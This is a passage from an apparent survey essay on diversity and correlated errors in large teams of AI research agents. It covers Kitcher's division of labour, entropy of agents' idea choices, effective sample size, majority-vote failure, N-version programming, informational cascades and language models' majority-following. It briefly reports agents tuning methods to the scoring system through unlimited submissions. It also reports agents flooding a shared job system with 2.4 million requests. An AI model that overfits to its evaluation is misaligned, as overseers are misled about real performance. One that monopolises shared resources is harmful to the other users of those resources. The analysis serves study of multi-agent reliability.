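Offering agents credit might not solve this. Kitcher's chemists choose methods one at a time, and each can see what the others have chosen. If ten copies all check at the same moment and see that everyone is using crystallography, each can work out that it would do better by switching alone, and all ten may switch. The group's chance of success would then fall from 47.5% to 28.5%.

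Whoever runs the agents can tell them what to work on. Kitcher imagines a "philosopher-monarch" with complete control over scientists to pose the problem of how to divide them among methods, and an AI laboratory has roughly this power over its agents. It can assign an agent to the less promising method without compensating it, but it still needs some idea of which methods are worth covering.

Asaria and colleagues let lead agents compete for computing grants and give some the role of maverick and others that of follower. The agents also present results at periodic conferences instead of sharing everything immediately. In the philosopher Kevin Zollman's network models, communities that share everything immediately can settle on an idea too early, which is one reason to delay sharing. Even so, when the agents were asked in general terms to improve the training of language models, their work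 converged on one idea, growing a large model out of a smaller trained one. The idea may have been a good choice, since one laboratory reported reaching the same quality with about 30% less compute, though others that tested it disagree. Without a run that leaves out the roles, it is hard to tell whether they added any variety.

### Nine agents with directions and nine without

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tested assigned directions more directly. Their agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels to learn from. The problem is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

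$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model's result} - \text{weak teacher's result}}{\text{result with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher's result}}.$$

A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a score of 0.23.

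The researchers then ran two teams of nine agents, all on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace and could read its teammates' findings on a forum and download their code. In one team, each agent also received a starting direction, which Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), describes as deliberately vague. For example, one agent was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to think about reweighting the training data.

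The team with directions reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The team without them improved more slowly and finished at almost three times the human score, or a little under 0.69. The teams differed only in their starting instructions, yet their final scores were nearly 0.3 apart.

To measure variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families: self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions), ensembles, distillation, data filtering, confidence weighting, loss functions, unsupervised elicitation, curriculum, model internals, evolutionary methods, and other. At each step they calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' current choices. If $f_j$ is the fraction of agents working on family $j$, the entropy in bits is

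$$H = -\sum_j f_j \log_2 f_j.$$

With nine agents on nine different families, every fraction is 1/9 and the entropy is $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits. This is the most that nine agents can reach, even with eleven families available. If seven agents work on self-training and the other two on a family each, the entropy is

$$\tfrac{7}{9}\log_2\tfrac{9}{7} + 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{9}\log_2 9 \approx 0.28 + 0.70 \approx 0.99.$$

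Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally popular families that would have the same entropy. This number is nine in the spread-out case and about two in the crowded one. An entropy somewhat below the maximum is not a concern, because nine agents choosing at random among eleven families would average only about 2.5 bits.

The entropy of the team without directions dropped quickly as its agents converged on a few families of ideas, such as self-training, while the other team stayed spread out. But entropy depends on how the ideas are sorted into families, and it doesn't measure their quality. Nine agents trying very different kinds of self-training would score zero, and nine trying bad ideas from nine families would score 3.17.

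Reading one another's posts may have led the agents to converge, as seeing scores led the agents in Maier's account to crowd around an early leader, but this is probably not the whole explanation. In earlier development runs, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and this pool was also heavily skewed towards self-training. More rounds of sampling and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it. The model seems to be biased towards self-training already, and a forum may strengthen that bias.

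Agents that started from ready-made ideas got much worse results than agents that started from vague directions, partly because they had committed to their ideas, many of which sounded principled but failed in practice. Imposing a fixed workflow also hurt results. It seems better to vary where agents start than to prescribe what they do afterwards.

Several methods worked that the researchers had expected to fail, which is what Kitcher's argument would lead one to hope for. One method, which reached 0.93, looked for a direction in the strong model's internal activity that separates true from false, then refined the model by trying small random changes. Another, which reached 0.75, kept the training examples whose weak labels best fitted how the strong model grouped them.

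The comparison between the teams is limited because each condition had only one team. The published confidence bands for entropy come from resampling individual agents as if they were independent, but the agents shared a forum, so the bands are probably too narrow. The directions may have helped by containing good advice rather than by adding variety. Giving all nine agents the same well-chosen direction would help to distinguish these two explanations.

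A high PGR did not guarantee a generally useful method either. Agents could submit predictions to the scoring system as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test. When the researchers tested the best method on new data, it scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The next best scored 0.75 on mathematics and reduced performance on code.

The researchers also tried one method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4, where it improved the result by only 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, well below the best. It relied on the strong model's initial preferences between pairs of answers, which were too weak on production data to be useful. The researchers suspect that they measured these preferences poorly, since they tried only one simple way. They also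 raise the possibility that the agents' ideas exploit features of the particular models and data they were working on. Assigning the nine agents different directions doesn't prevent this when they are all improving their scores on the same dataset.

### Identical choices and shared resources

Anthropic has found convergence in much less structured settings. In one case, 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to have each agent create something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which makes images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

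Identical choices do more harm when agents need to take turns. In repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, Anthropic's agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time. In another experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. This is weaker evidence of similarity than the branch names, because quite different agents might also have flooded the system if each wanted its own jobs to go first.

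The same difficulty appears in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), where three or four agents repeatedly decided, without communicating, whether to request a unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. Random requests, made with a probability that matched average demand to capacity, would have overloaded the resource in 26 to 31% of rounds. Smaller models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds and larger ones in 72.5%.

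The agents, however, were trying to maximise their own payoffs, not to protect the system. With three agents and room for one, self-interested agents choosing independently would each end up making requests half the time, which overloads the system in half the rounds. Self-interest could therefore explain much of the smaller models' figure. The larger models' figure is harder to explain this way, but Mori and Johnson warn that other conditions also varied between runs.

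Independent random choice would be a simple way to spread agents out. In the crystallography example, if each of the ten agents chose crystallography with a probability of 0.6, the group would succeed about 61% of the time, nearly as often as with the best fixed split. But the choices have to be independent. If all ten agents used the same random number, they would all choose the same method, and the group would succeed only 40% of the time, less often than if they had all chosen crystallography.

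*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) shows agents making almost exactly this mistake. Four agents had to decide separately whether to participate, and the group did best if about a third took part. Each agent's prompt also contained a long identification number. Agents running on GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to treat this number as a random draw and participate if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range.

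This worked well when each agent had its own random identifier. When all four shared the same one, they made the same choice in 91% of groups on GPT-6 Sol and 88% on Gemini, compared with about 20% for independent choices. Their loss, the squared distance from the target of one third, was 3.5 to 3.8 times what independent choices would give. Different identifiers didn't always help, because some common types begin with their creation time. Those created at the same moment are similar, and they currently fall in the lowest third. Agents given these identifiers participated more than 90% of the time.

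The original prompt never asked for random choices, so Ezaki and colleagues added an instruction to choose at random and independently of the others. With a shared identifier, 61% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 69% of the Gemini groups were still unanimous, compared with the 18% and 40% expected from independent choices. Giving each agent its own random number did work. In all 768 answers, agents on three models participated exactly when their number was below one third. This suggests using ordinary code to draw research directions at random and tell each agent the result.

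### Separate groups on the Navier–Stokes problem

OpenAI both assigned directions to its agents and separated them in its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The question was whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Of the official problem's four versions, OpenAI gave A and B, which say that flows stay smooth, to some groups of agents, and C and D, which say that flows can break down, to others. Agents could exchange messages only within their own group, and OpenAI encouraged the groups to take different approaches.

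OpenAI later used its coding agent Codex, with human help, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts described the human role to The New York Times as "like a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups" (*OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*). A group that had received such insights proved version C, which also settled D, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

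The arrangement fits Kitcher's argument. If every agent had thought smoothness more likely and worked only on versions A and B, the group would probably not have found a proof of breakdown. Keeping groups apart at first and pooling their insights later also gives several approaches time to develop before everyone settles on one. But nobody knows which versions the agents would have chosen on their own, or whether one large group would have found the proof just as quickly.

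Much else changed during the run. Nearly 100 agents had worked for about 50 hours on an easier question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and had shown that smooth flows can break down under those equations too. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. It also switched to a further-trained version of its model partway through. Any of these changes could have been decisive, and the size of the successful group, which had about 10,000 agents running at once, could have been too.

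OpenAI also used different groups for different versions of the other Millennium Prize problems, and did not report solving those. This isn't much evidence against separation, because OpenAI had moved agents away from those problems. A fair test would compare one large group with several separate ones on a range of problems, using the same model and the same total number of tokens. The Navier–Stokes work took about 130 billion output tokens, so starting with questions on the scale of the Euler one would take less compute.

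## Correlated errors and what agreement among copies is worth

Separating groups of agents, as OpenAI did, keeps errors from spreading between groups through messages, but the groups can still make the same mistakes. Agents' errors are correlated if they fall on the same questions more often than they would by chance. For example, two agents that are each wrong on 10% of questions would both be wrong on only 1% if their errors were independent, but with correlated errors they might both be wrong on 6%.

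If ten copies separately conclude that a change to a training recipe helps, their agreement is therefore worth less than ten independent confirmations.

### Why agents that never communicate fail together

Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Each copy chooses its words partly at random, so two copies with the same prompt will not write the same text. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, notes that they still make the same systematic mistakes.

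Different models can share training data, so a false claim that appears on thousands of websites may reach all of them. A company that trains its model on another model's answers may also pass on that model's errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models from 20 providers and found little variety in how they write. They suspect that similar data, architectures and training methods are responsible.

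Agents can also make the same choice because their prompts share a detail. When Ezaki and colleagues gave four agents the same identification number, the agents usually made the same choice. Identical prompts were not enough to cause this. Without any identifier, groups of four agents on GPT-6 Sol were unanimous 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected by chance. The agents were using the identifier to decide, and it could affect different models in the same way. They also found that on 64 identifiers chosen for a test, GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models agreed in 91 to 95% of cases, compared with 53% expected by chance. In a research program, the shared detail might be a wrong unit in the task description.

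Shared tools also cause correlated errors. If 1,000 agents call the same buggy statistics library, they will all get the same wrong number, whichever models they run on.

### How many independent agents a group is worth

Suppose $n$ agents each estimate a quantity, such as the effect of longer warm-up on a model's loss, and the program averages their estimates. Each agent's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two agents' errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the sum of the errors has $n$ terms of $\sigma^2$, one for each agent, and $n(n-1)$ terms of $\rho\sigma^2$, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

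$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right].$$

An average of $m$ independent agents would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of agents:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

With 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.3, this is 1,000/300.7, or about 3.3.

| Correlation | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Ceiling ($1/\rho$) |
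|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The ceiling exists because averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between agents, so a variance of $\rho\sigma^2$ remains however many agents there are. At a correlation of 0.3, ten agents already provide about four-fifths of the maximum effective sample size. A correlation of only 0.01, which would be hard to detect in a small test, reduces the effective size of a group of 1,000 by more than 90%.

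Measured correlations tend to be much higher than that. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

The formula can still be too optimistic. Correlation measures whether errors rise and fall together from question to question, so it misses an error that is the same on every question. If every agent overestimates every improvement by 0.01, averaging will not remove that bias, and $\rho$ will not reflect it.

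### Where majority votes break down

Many questions don't have numerical answers to average, so programs often take a vote. The classic argument for voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with the same probability $p$, and their errors are independent. If $p$ is above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

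Copies can satisfy the condition on $p$ and still fail to reach certainty. Suppose each copy is right 85% of the time on 90% of the questions and 35% of the time on the other 10%, which are misleading. Overall, each copy is right $0.9 \times 0.85 + 0.1 \times 0.35 = 80\%$ of the time.

| Voters | Majority right, if every question has $p$ = 80% | Majority right, with mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|
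| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% |
| 11 | 99% | 91% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | 90% |

On the misleading questions, about 650 of the 1,001 copies give the wrong answer, so the majority is almost always wrong, whereas a single copy would be right 35% of the time. Past a certain number of voters, adding more no longer helps on the ordinary questions but still hurts on the misleading ones, so eleven voters do slightly better here than 1,001.

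The split in the votes is still useful. In this example, votes split about 85 to 15 on ordinary questions and about 65 to 35 on misleading ones, so a program could send every question with a narrow majority to a different kind of check. This would miss questions where 95% of copies give the same wrong answer.

When a question has many possible answers, a vote can be right even if most copies are wrong. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that if the most common answer wins, a large vote is right whenever the correct answer is the model's most common one. A model that is right 35% of the time may be good enough if its wrong answers are spread over many values. But wrong answers are often the same. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.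 A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the voting method could not be used to identify which one.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and the majority output is used. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do.

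Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

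Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. In a preliminary analysis, all the common faults appeared in programs from both universities, so a shared teacher is an unlikely explanation. Programs with the same fault did not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures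 in each affected program, but it made more than one program fail at once only eight times.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) notes that majority votes among three of the programs were still about ten times more reliable on average than single programs, though some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. N-version programming never spread far beyond safety-critical systems, partly because of its cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models can write many versions cheaply.

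### Some questions are hard for everyone

A year before the experiment appeared, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained how programs can fail together even if nothing connects the people who write them. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input $x$. Two programs written separately both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over inputs gives

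$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta).$$

Programs fail together only as often as they would if their failures were independent when every input is equally hard. Any variation in difficulty makes them fail together more often.

Repeated answers from one model fit this description well. Once the question and prompt are fixed, each answer is a separate random draw, so errors are correlated only because some questions are harder for that model than others. In the voting example, the probability of a wrong answer, $\theta$, is 0.15 on most questions and 0.65 on the misleading ones. Its mean is 0.20 and its variance is 0.0225, so two copies are both wrong on 6.25% of questions, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Dividing this variance by the variance of a single copy's errors, $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, gives a correlation of 0.14.

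By the formula for averages, a large group of copies with this correlation is equivalent to about seven independent agents. If seven independent voters were each right 80% of the time, their majority would be right on 97% of questions, but the copies' majority is right on at most about 91%, however many vote. The effective number of agents measures how much averaging reduces random error. It is less informative about majority votes, which can be reliably wrong on questions that mislead most voters.

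Eckhardt and Lee worked through cases with invented distributions of difficulty. In one, a single program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a vote of five programs would fail on fewer than one input in a billion, but with uneven difficulty, reaching that rate takes 17 programs. In another case, adding programs improves the vote until there are seven, and adding more makes it worse, as in the table above.

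### Different models, same wrong answers

All of this could be harmless for a program that uses several models, if the models got different questions wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' errors overlap, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

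| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random guessing | 13% | 33% |

Some pairs agreed far more often than average. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and measured the models' errors against their own ratings. The errors of a typical pair of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, although such ratings are subjective.

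More accurate models agreed more on their errors. On Helm, if both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they gave the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often. Coming from the same company added only about 2 points. On the Hugging Face data, accuracy added about 5 points, less than coming from the same company (about 7) or having the same architecture (about 8).

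These figures may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions, since two models can fail on the same hard question without having anything else in common. Counting only identical wrong answers partly addresses this, because difficulty explains why both models are wrong but not why they choose the same wrong option. But if hard questions tend to have an especially tempting wrong option, strong models will agree on it more often, because they fail mostly on hard questions, even if their reasoning is no more alike. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for this.

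Tieman and Markou controlled for question difficulty more carefully. On ten benchmarks, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would coincide, and corrected each pair's agreement accordingly. They also held the models' accuracy constant. They measured how alike two models were by testing how well their responses to a separate set of open-ended chat prompts compressed together, since texts with a similar structure compress into less space. After the controls, pairs that were less alike shared fewer wrong answers. The correlation between dissimilarity and shared wrong answers was modest, averaging −0.22, but it was negative on all ten benchmarks. All pairs faced the same questions, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the pattern.

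A shared error misleads the program whether the question was hard or the models were alike, so its cause hardly affects what agreement is worth. The cause does matter for choosing a remedy, because switching models won't help if the question is hard for every model.

All models seem to fail on some of the same questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that every model failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, so pairwise measurements can understate how often a whole group fails. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a universal failure. But multiple-choice tests may hide such failures, since at least one of 67 models is likely to guess correctly. When Chen asked graduate-level science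 questions without giving options, every model failed on the same 12.7% of them.

All these figures come from questions with short, known answers. Tieman and Markou leave tool-using agents to future work, and the results for them are hard to predict. A long research task gives agents more opportunities to diverge, which should make their errors less correlated. But agents also build on their own earlier output, so a shared bias can compound. The misread null results in the experiment with 936 agents don't show which effect is stronger, because measuring a correlation would require many agents to work on the same set of problems.

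### Making errors less alike

The simplest remedy is resampling, which means running the same model again on the same prompt. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), fifteen small models made Fermi estimates, which are rough numerical estimates. Each model's repeated answers to a question scattered independently around its own average, so the mean of more samples was closer to that average. But the average was often wrong, and resampling could not correct it. Other models were often wrong in the same direction. Estimates from different models had a correlation of 0.59, which makes 30 of them equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones.

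Varying the prompts may change what agents try without changing what they get wrong. *Model Capability Dominates* describes using prompts that called for trying small cases first in some attempts at a competition problem and working backwards in others. The different strategies were supposed to lead to different mistakes, but the idea failed, and the accuracy of the individual attempts mattered much more. This is compatible with the success of assigned directions in Wen and colleagues' study, where the aim was to try many ideas and a scoring system picked out the good ones.

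Using different model families helps a little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open models from five families on the same true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity with a simple classifier called a probe. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim was only slightly lower for different-family pairs (8.9%, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs), and with another type of probe it was higher (8.9%, compared with 8.4%).

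The reason is that shared errors also depend on how often each model is wrong. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, both do so at the rate

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose two models each have an error rate of 20%. Reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the rate of shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers the rate of shared errors to 6.8%. Pairing a model with a more accurate one from the same family can therefore work better than pairing it with a less accurate one from a different family.

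These studies compare different models from one family with models from different families, so they may understate the benefit of replacing exact copies. Chen found that a mixed group of models beat repeated samples from one model of similar quality, though combining models rarely beat the best single one. Tieman and Markou assembled groups of five models that differed as much as possible by their compression measure. Under majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of equally accurate models.

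Mixing model families also requires care in counting votes. If 900 agents run on one model and 100 on others, the 900 win every vote when they all agree, although they may be worth little more than one independent voter. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes that each family vote internally and then cast a single vote. This works best when the families differ greatly in size and each is usually right.

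Different methods can do more than different models, at least in theory. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs written by different methods, $A$ and $B$, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two agents using different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose method $A$ fails on 10% of one half of the questions and 30% of the other half, and method $B$ does the reverse. Each fails 20% of the time. Two agents using $A$ both fail on 5% of questions, but one using $A$ and one using $B$ both fail on only 3%, below the 4% that independence would give. In research, the two methods might be deriving a result mathematically and simulating it.

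Littlewood and colleagues add that a pair of very different methods can do worse than a pair of similar ones if one of the different methods is much less reliable. When the methods are equally good and one agent's objection is enough to stop a false result, spreading the agents as evenly as possible across the methods works best. For example, five agents with three methods should split two, two and one. No such simple rule holds for majority votes.

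New data can help even when the agents and methods stay the same. If 100 agents analyse the same two training runs, they all see the same chance fluctuations and may all reach the same wrong conclusion. More training runs, unlike more analyses of the same two, reduce the effect of those fluctuations.

A program can estimate the correlation on problems whose answers it already knows, but real research questions may be harder or mislead agents in different ways. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that doesn't require known answers. They ask each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and whether it is smaller. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. After correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30 and 78% of the false claims that pairs of models both accepted in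 their written answers. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim but at least one rejected the true one, so they didn't share a contradiction.

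## How a mistaken assumption spreads through a group

A shared mistaken assumption is a false premise that later work relies on and no longer tests. It spreads through messages and the shared record, so agents running on different models can all pick it up. Correlated errors, by contrast, can arise among agents that never communicate.

### From a provisional claim to an accepted fact

Suppose an early agent posts a baseline loss of 3.25 when the true value is 3.20. The post calls the figure provisional because it comes from one run with a new script that nobody has checked. Another agent condenses 200 posts into a one-page summary and writes "baseline: 3.25", omitting the caveat, although nobody has lied or misread anything. Other agents cite the summary, and soon thirty posts contain the figure. These posts look like independent confirmations even though they all rely on the same measurement.

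The figure then affects what the agents measure. To save compute, they skip baseline runs, and they follow up on any change that scores below 3.25. If one agent does rerun the baseline and gets 3.20, it may well decide that its own script is broken, because thirty posts list the baseline as 3.25.

Agents often fail to act on evidence against an error. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude read the transcripts of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems and mark where each error entered. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and errors typically took another two-thirds of the run to become visible. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged some problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

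Because all of these runs failed, they can't show how often agents use such evidence in time. Most came from small teams answering questions, and many of the errors were bad decisions rather than false facts. The runs still suggest that putting a correction where agents can read it is not enough.

*Building MCP-native hierarchical AI scientist ecosystems*, a perspective on many-agent science, argues that large teams need a structured record of where each claim came from, including the tool run, the version of the data and the experimental settings. In the example, such a record would show that all thirty posts rely on one run, so an agent could count them as a single measurement.

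### Copying choices and ignoring evidence

Only one agent in the baseline example had any evidence, but a group can also settle on a false belief when every member has some. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows this with a model in which people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person sees what the earlier people chose, but not the evidence they had. A cascade starts once it makes sense to follow the earlier choices regardless of one's own evidence.

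Suppose agents decide one after another whether a longer warm-up helps, starting from even odds. Each agent runs a small test that gives the right answer two times in three, independently of the others, and posts only its verdict. The first agent posts the result of its test. If the second agent's test agrees with the first verdict, it posts the same verdict. If the two disagree, the evidence is evenly balanced, so it flips a coin to choose.

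The first two verdicts are both right with probability

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{5}{9},$$

where the second term covers a wrong test followed by a lucky coin flip. By the same reasoning, they are both wrong with probability 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they differ.

Suppose the first two agents both posted that warm-up helps, but the third agent's test comes out negative. The first two verdicts put the odds that warm-up helps at 5 to 2. A negative test halves those odds to 5 to 4, so the third agent should still post that warm-up helps. The fourth agent can work out that the third would have posted this whatever its test showed. It therefore learns nothing from the third verdict and is in the same position as the third agent was, as is every agent after it.

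If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out and the third agent is in the position of the first. The chance that the group ends up right is therefore

$$\frac{5/9}{5/9 + 2/9} = \frac{5}{7}.$$

If each test is right with probability $p$, a group settles on the right answer with probability $p(1+p)/[2(1-p+p^2)]$. About 2 groups in 7 settle on the wrong answer when tests are right two-thirds of the time, and about 6% still do when tests are 90% accurate.

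| How the agents decide | Chance of being wrong |
|---|---|
| One agent goes by its own test | 33% |
| 1,000 agents post verdicts in turn | 29% |
| 3 agents pool their tests and take the majority | 26% |
| 101 agents pool their tests and take the majority | Less than 0.1% |

Three agents that compare their tests do better than a thousand that see only each other's verdicts. The thousand agents have plenty of evidence, but almost none of it is recorded. Using different models for the agents would not prevent this, because the comparison was calculated for agents whose errors are already independent.

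Posting the test results along with the verdicts helps. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when everyone can see the evidence, a long enough run of contrary results changes people's choices. Cascades are also fragile. If someone publishes a single negative test during the cascade in favour of warm-up, the odds fall from 5:2 to 5:4, and the next agent whose own test is negative will go by that test. But this works only if agents realise how little evidence the consensus rests on. An agent that mistook 1,000 verdicts for 1,000 independent tests would dismiss the new result.

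### How readily language models follow a majority

In the cascade model, agents copy other agents' choices because those choices carry information. Language models also follow the majority when its choices carry no information, as De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia showed in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026). They gave each agent in a group one of two arbitrary options, then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it every other agent's current option, and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and were not told to agree.

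An earlier version of the paper, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), reports that groups of 50 agents on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while groups on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. Let $m$ be the share of agents holding the first option minus the share holding the second. For nearly all the models, the chance that an agent chose the first option closely followed

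$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right],$$

where $\beta$, the "majority force", measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet, which tend to line up with those around them.

Suppose 60% of the group holds the first option, so $m$ is 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, an agent chooses the first option about 60% of the time, so the majority stays about the same size. With $\beta = 3.75$, it does so 82% of the time, and the majority grows. A group therefore drifts towards agreement only if $\beta$ is above 1. Complete agreement requires a higher $\beta$, because even in a unanimous group each agent switches with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. Among $N$ agents, the expected number of switches is below one only if $\beta$ is above $(\ln N)/2$, which is about 3.5 for 1,000 agents.

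For most models, $\beta$ fell as the group grew, which limits the size of group that can agree. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tested. The limit rose steeply with the models' scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well agree in much larger groups. The timing result for GPT-4 Turbo at 1,000 agents comes from a single run.

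Following the majority is sensible when the options are equally good, as when agents need to agree on a file format, but models may also do it when the majority is wrong. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up in which models had to pick the line that matched a reference line. On their own, the models were right every time. When the prompt indicated that a group had chosen the wrong line, the models began to choose it too, and they did so more often if the group was made up of "scientists" or "judges" than if it was made up of "kids" or "chatbots". A swarm whose agents all have the title of senior researcher might therefore conform more than one without titles.

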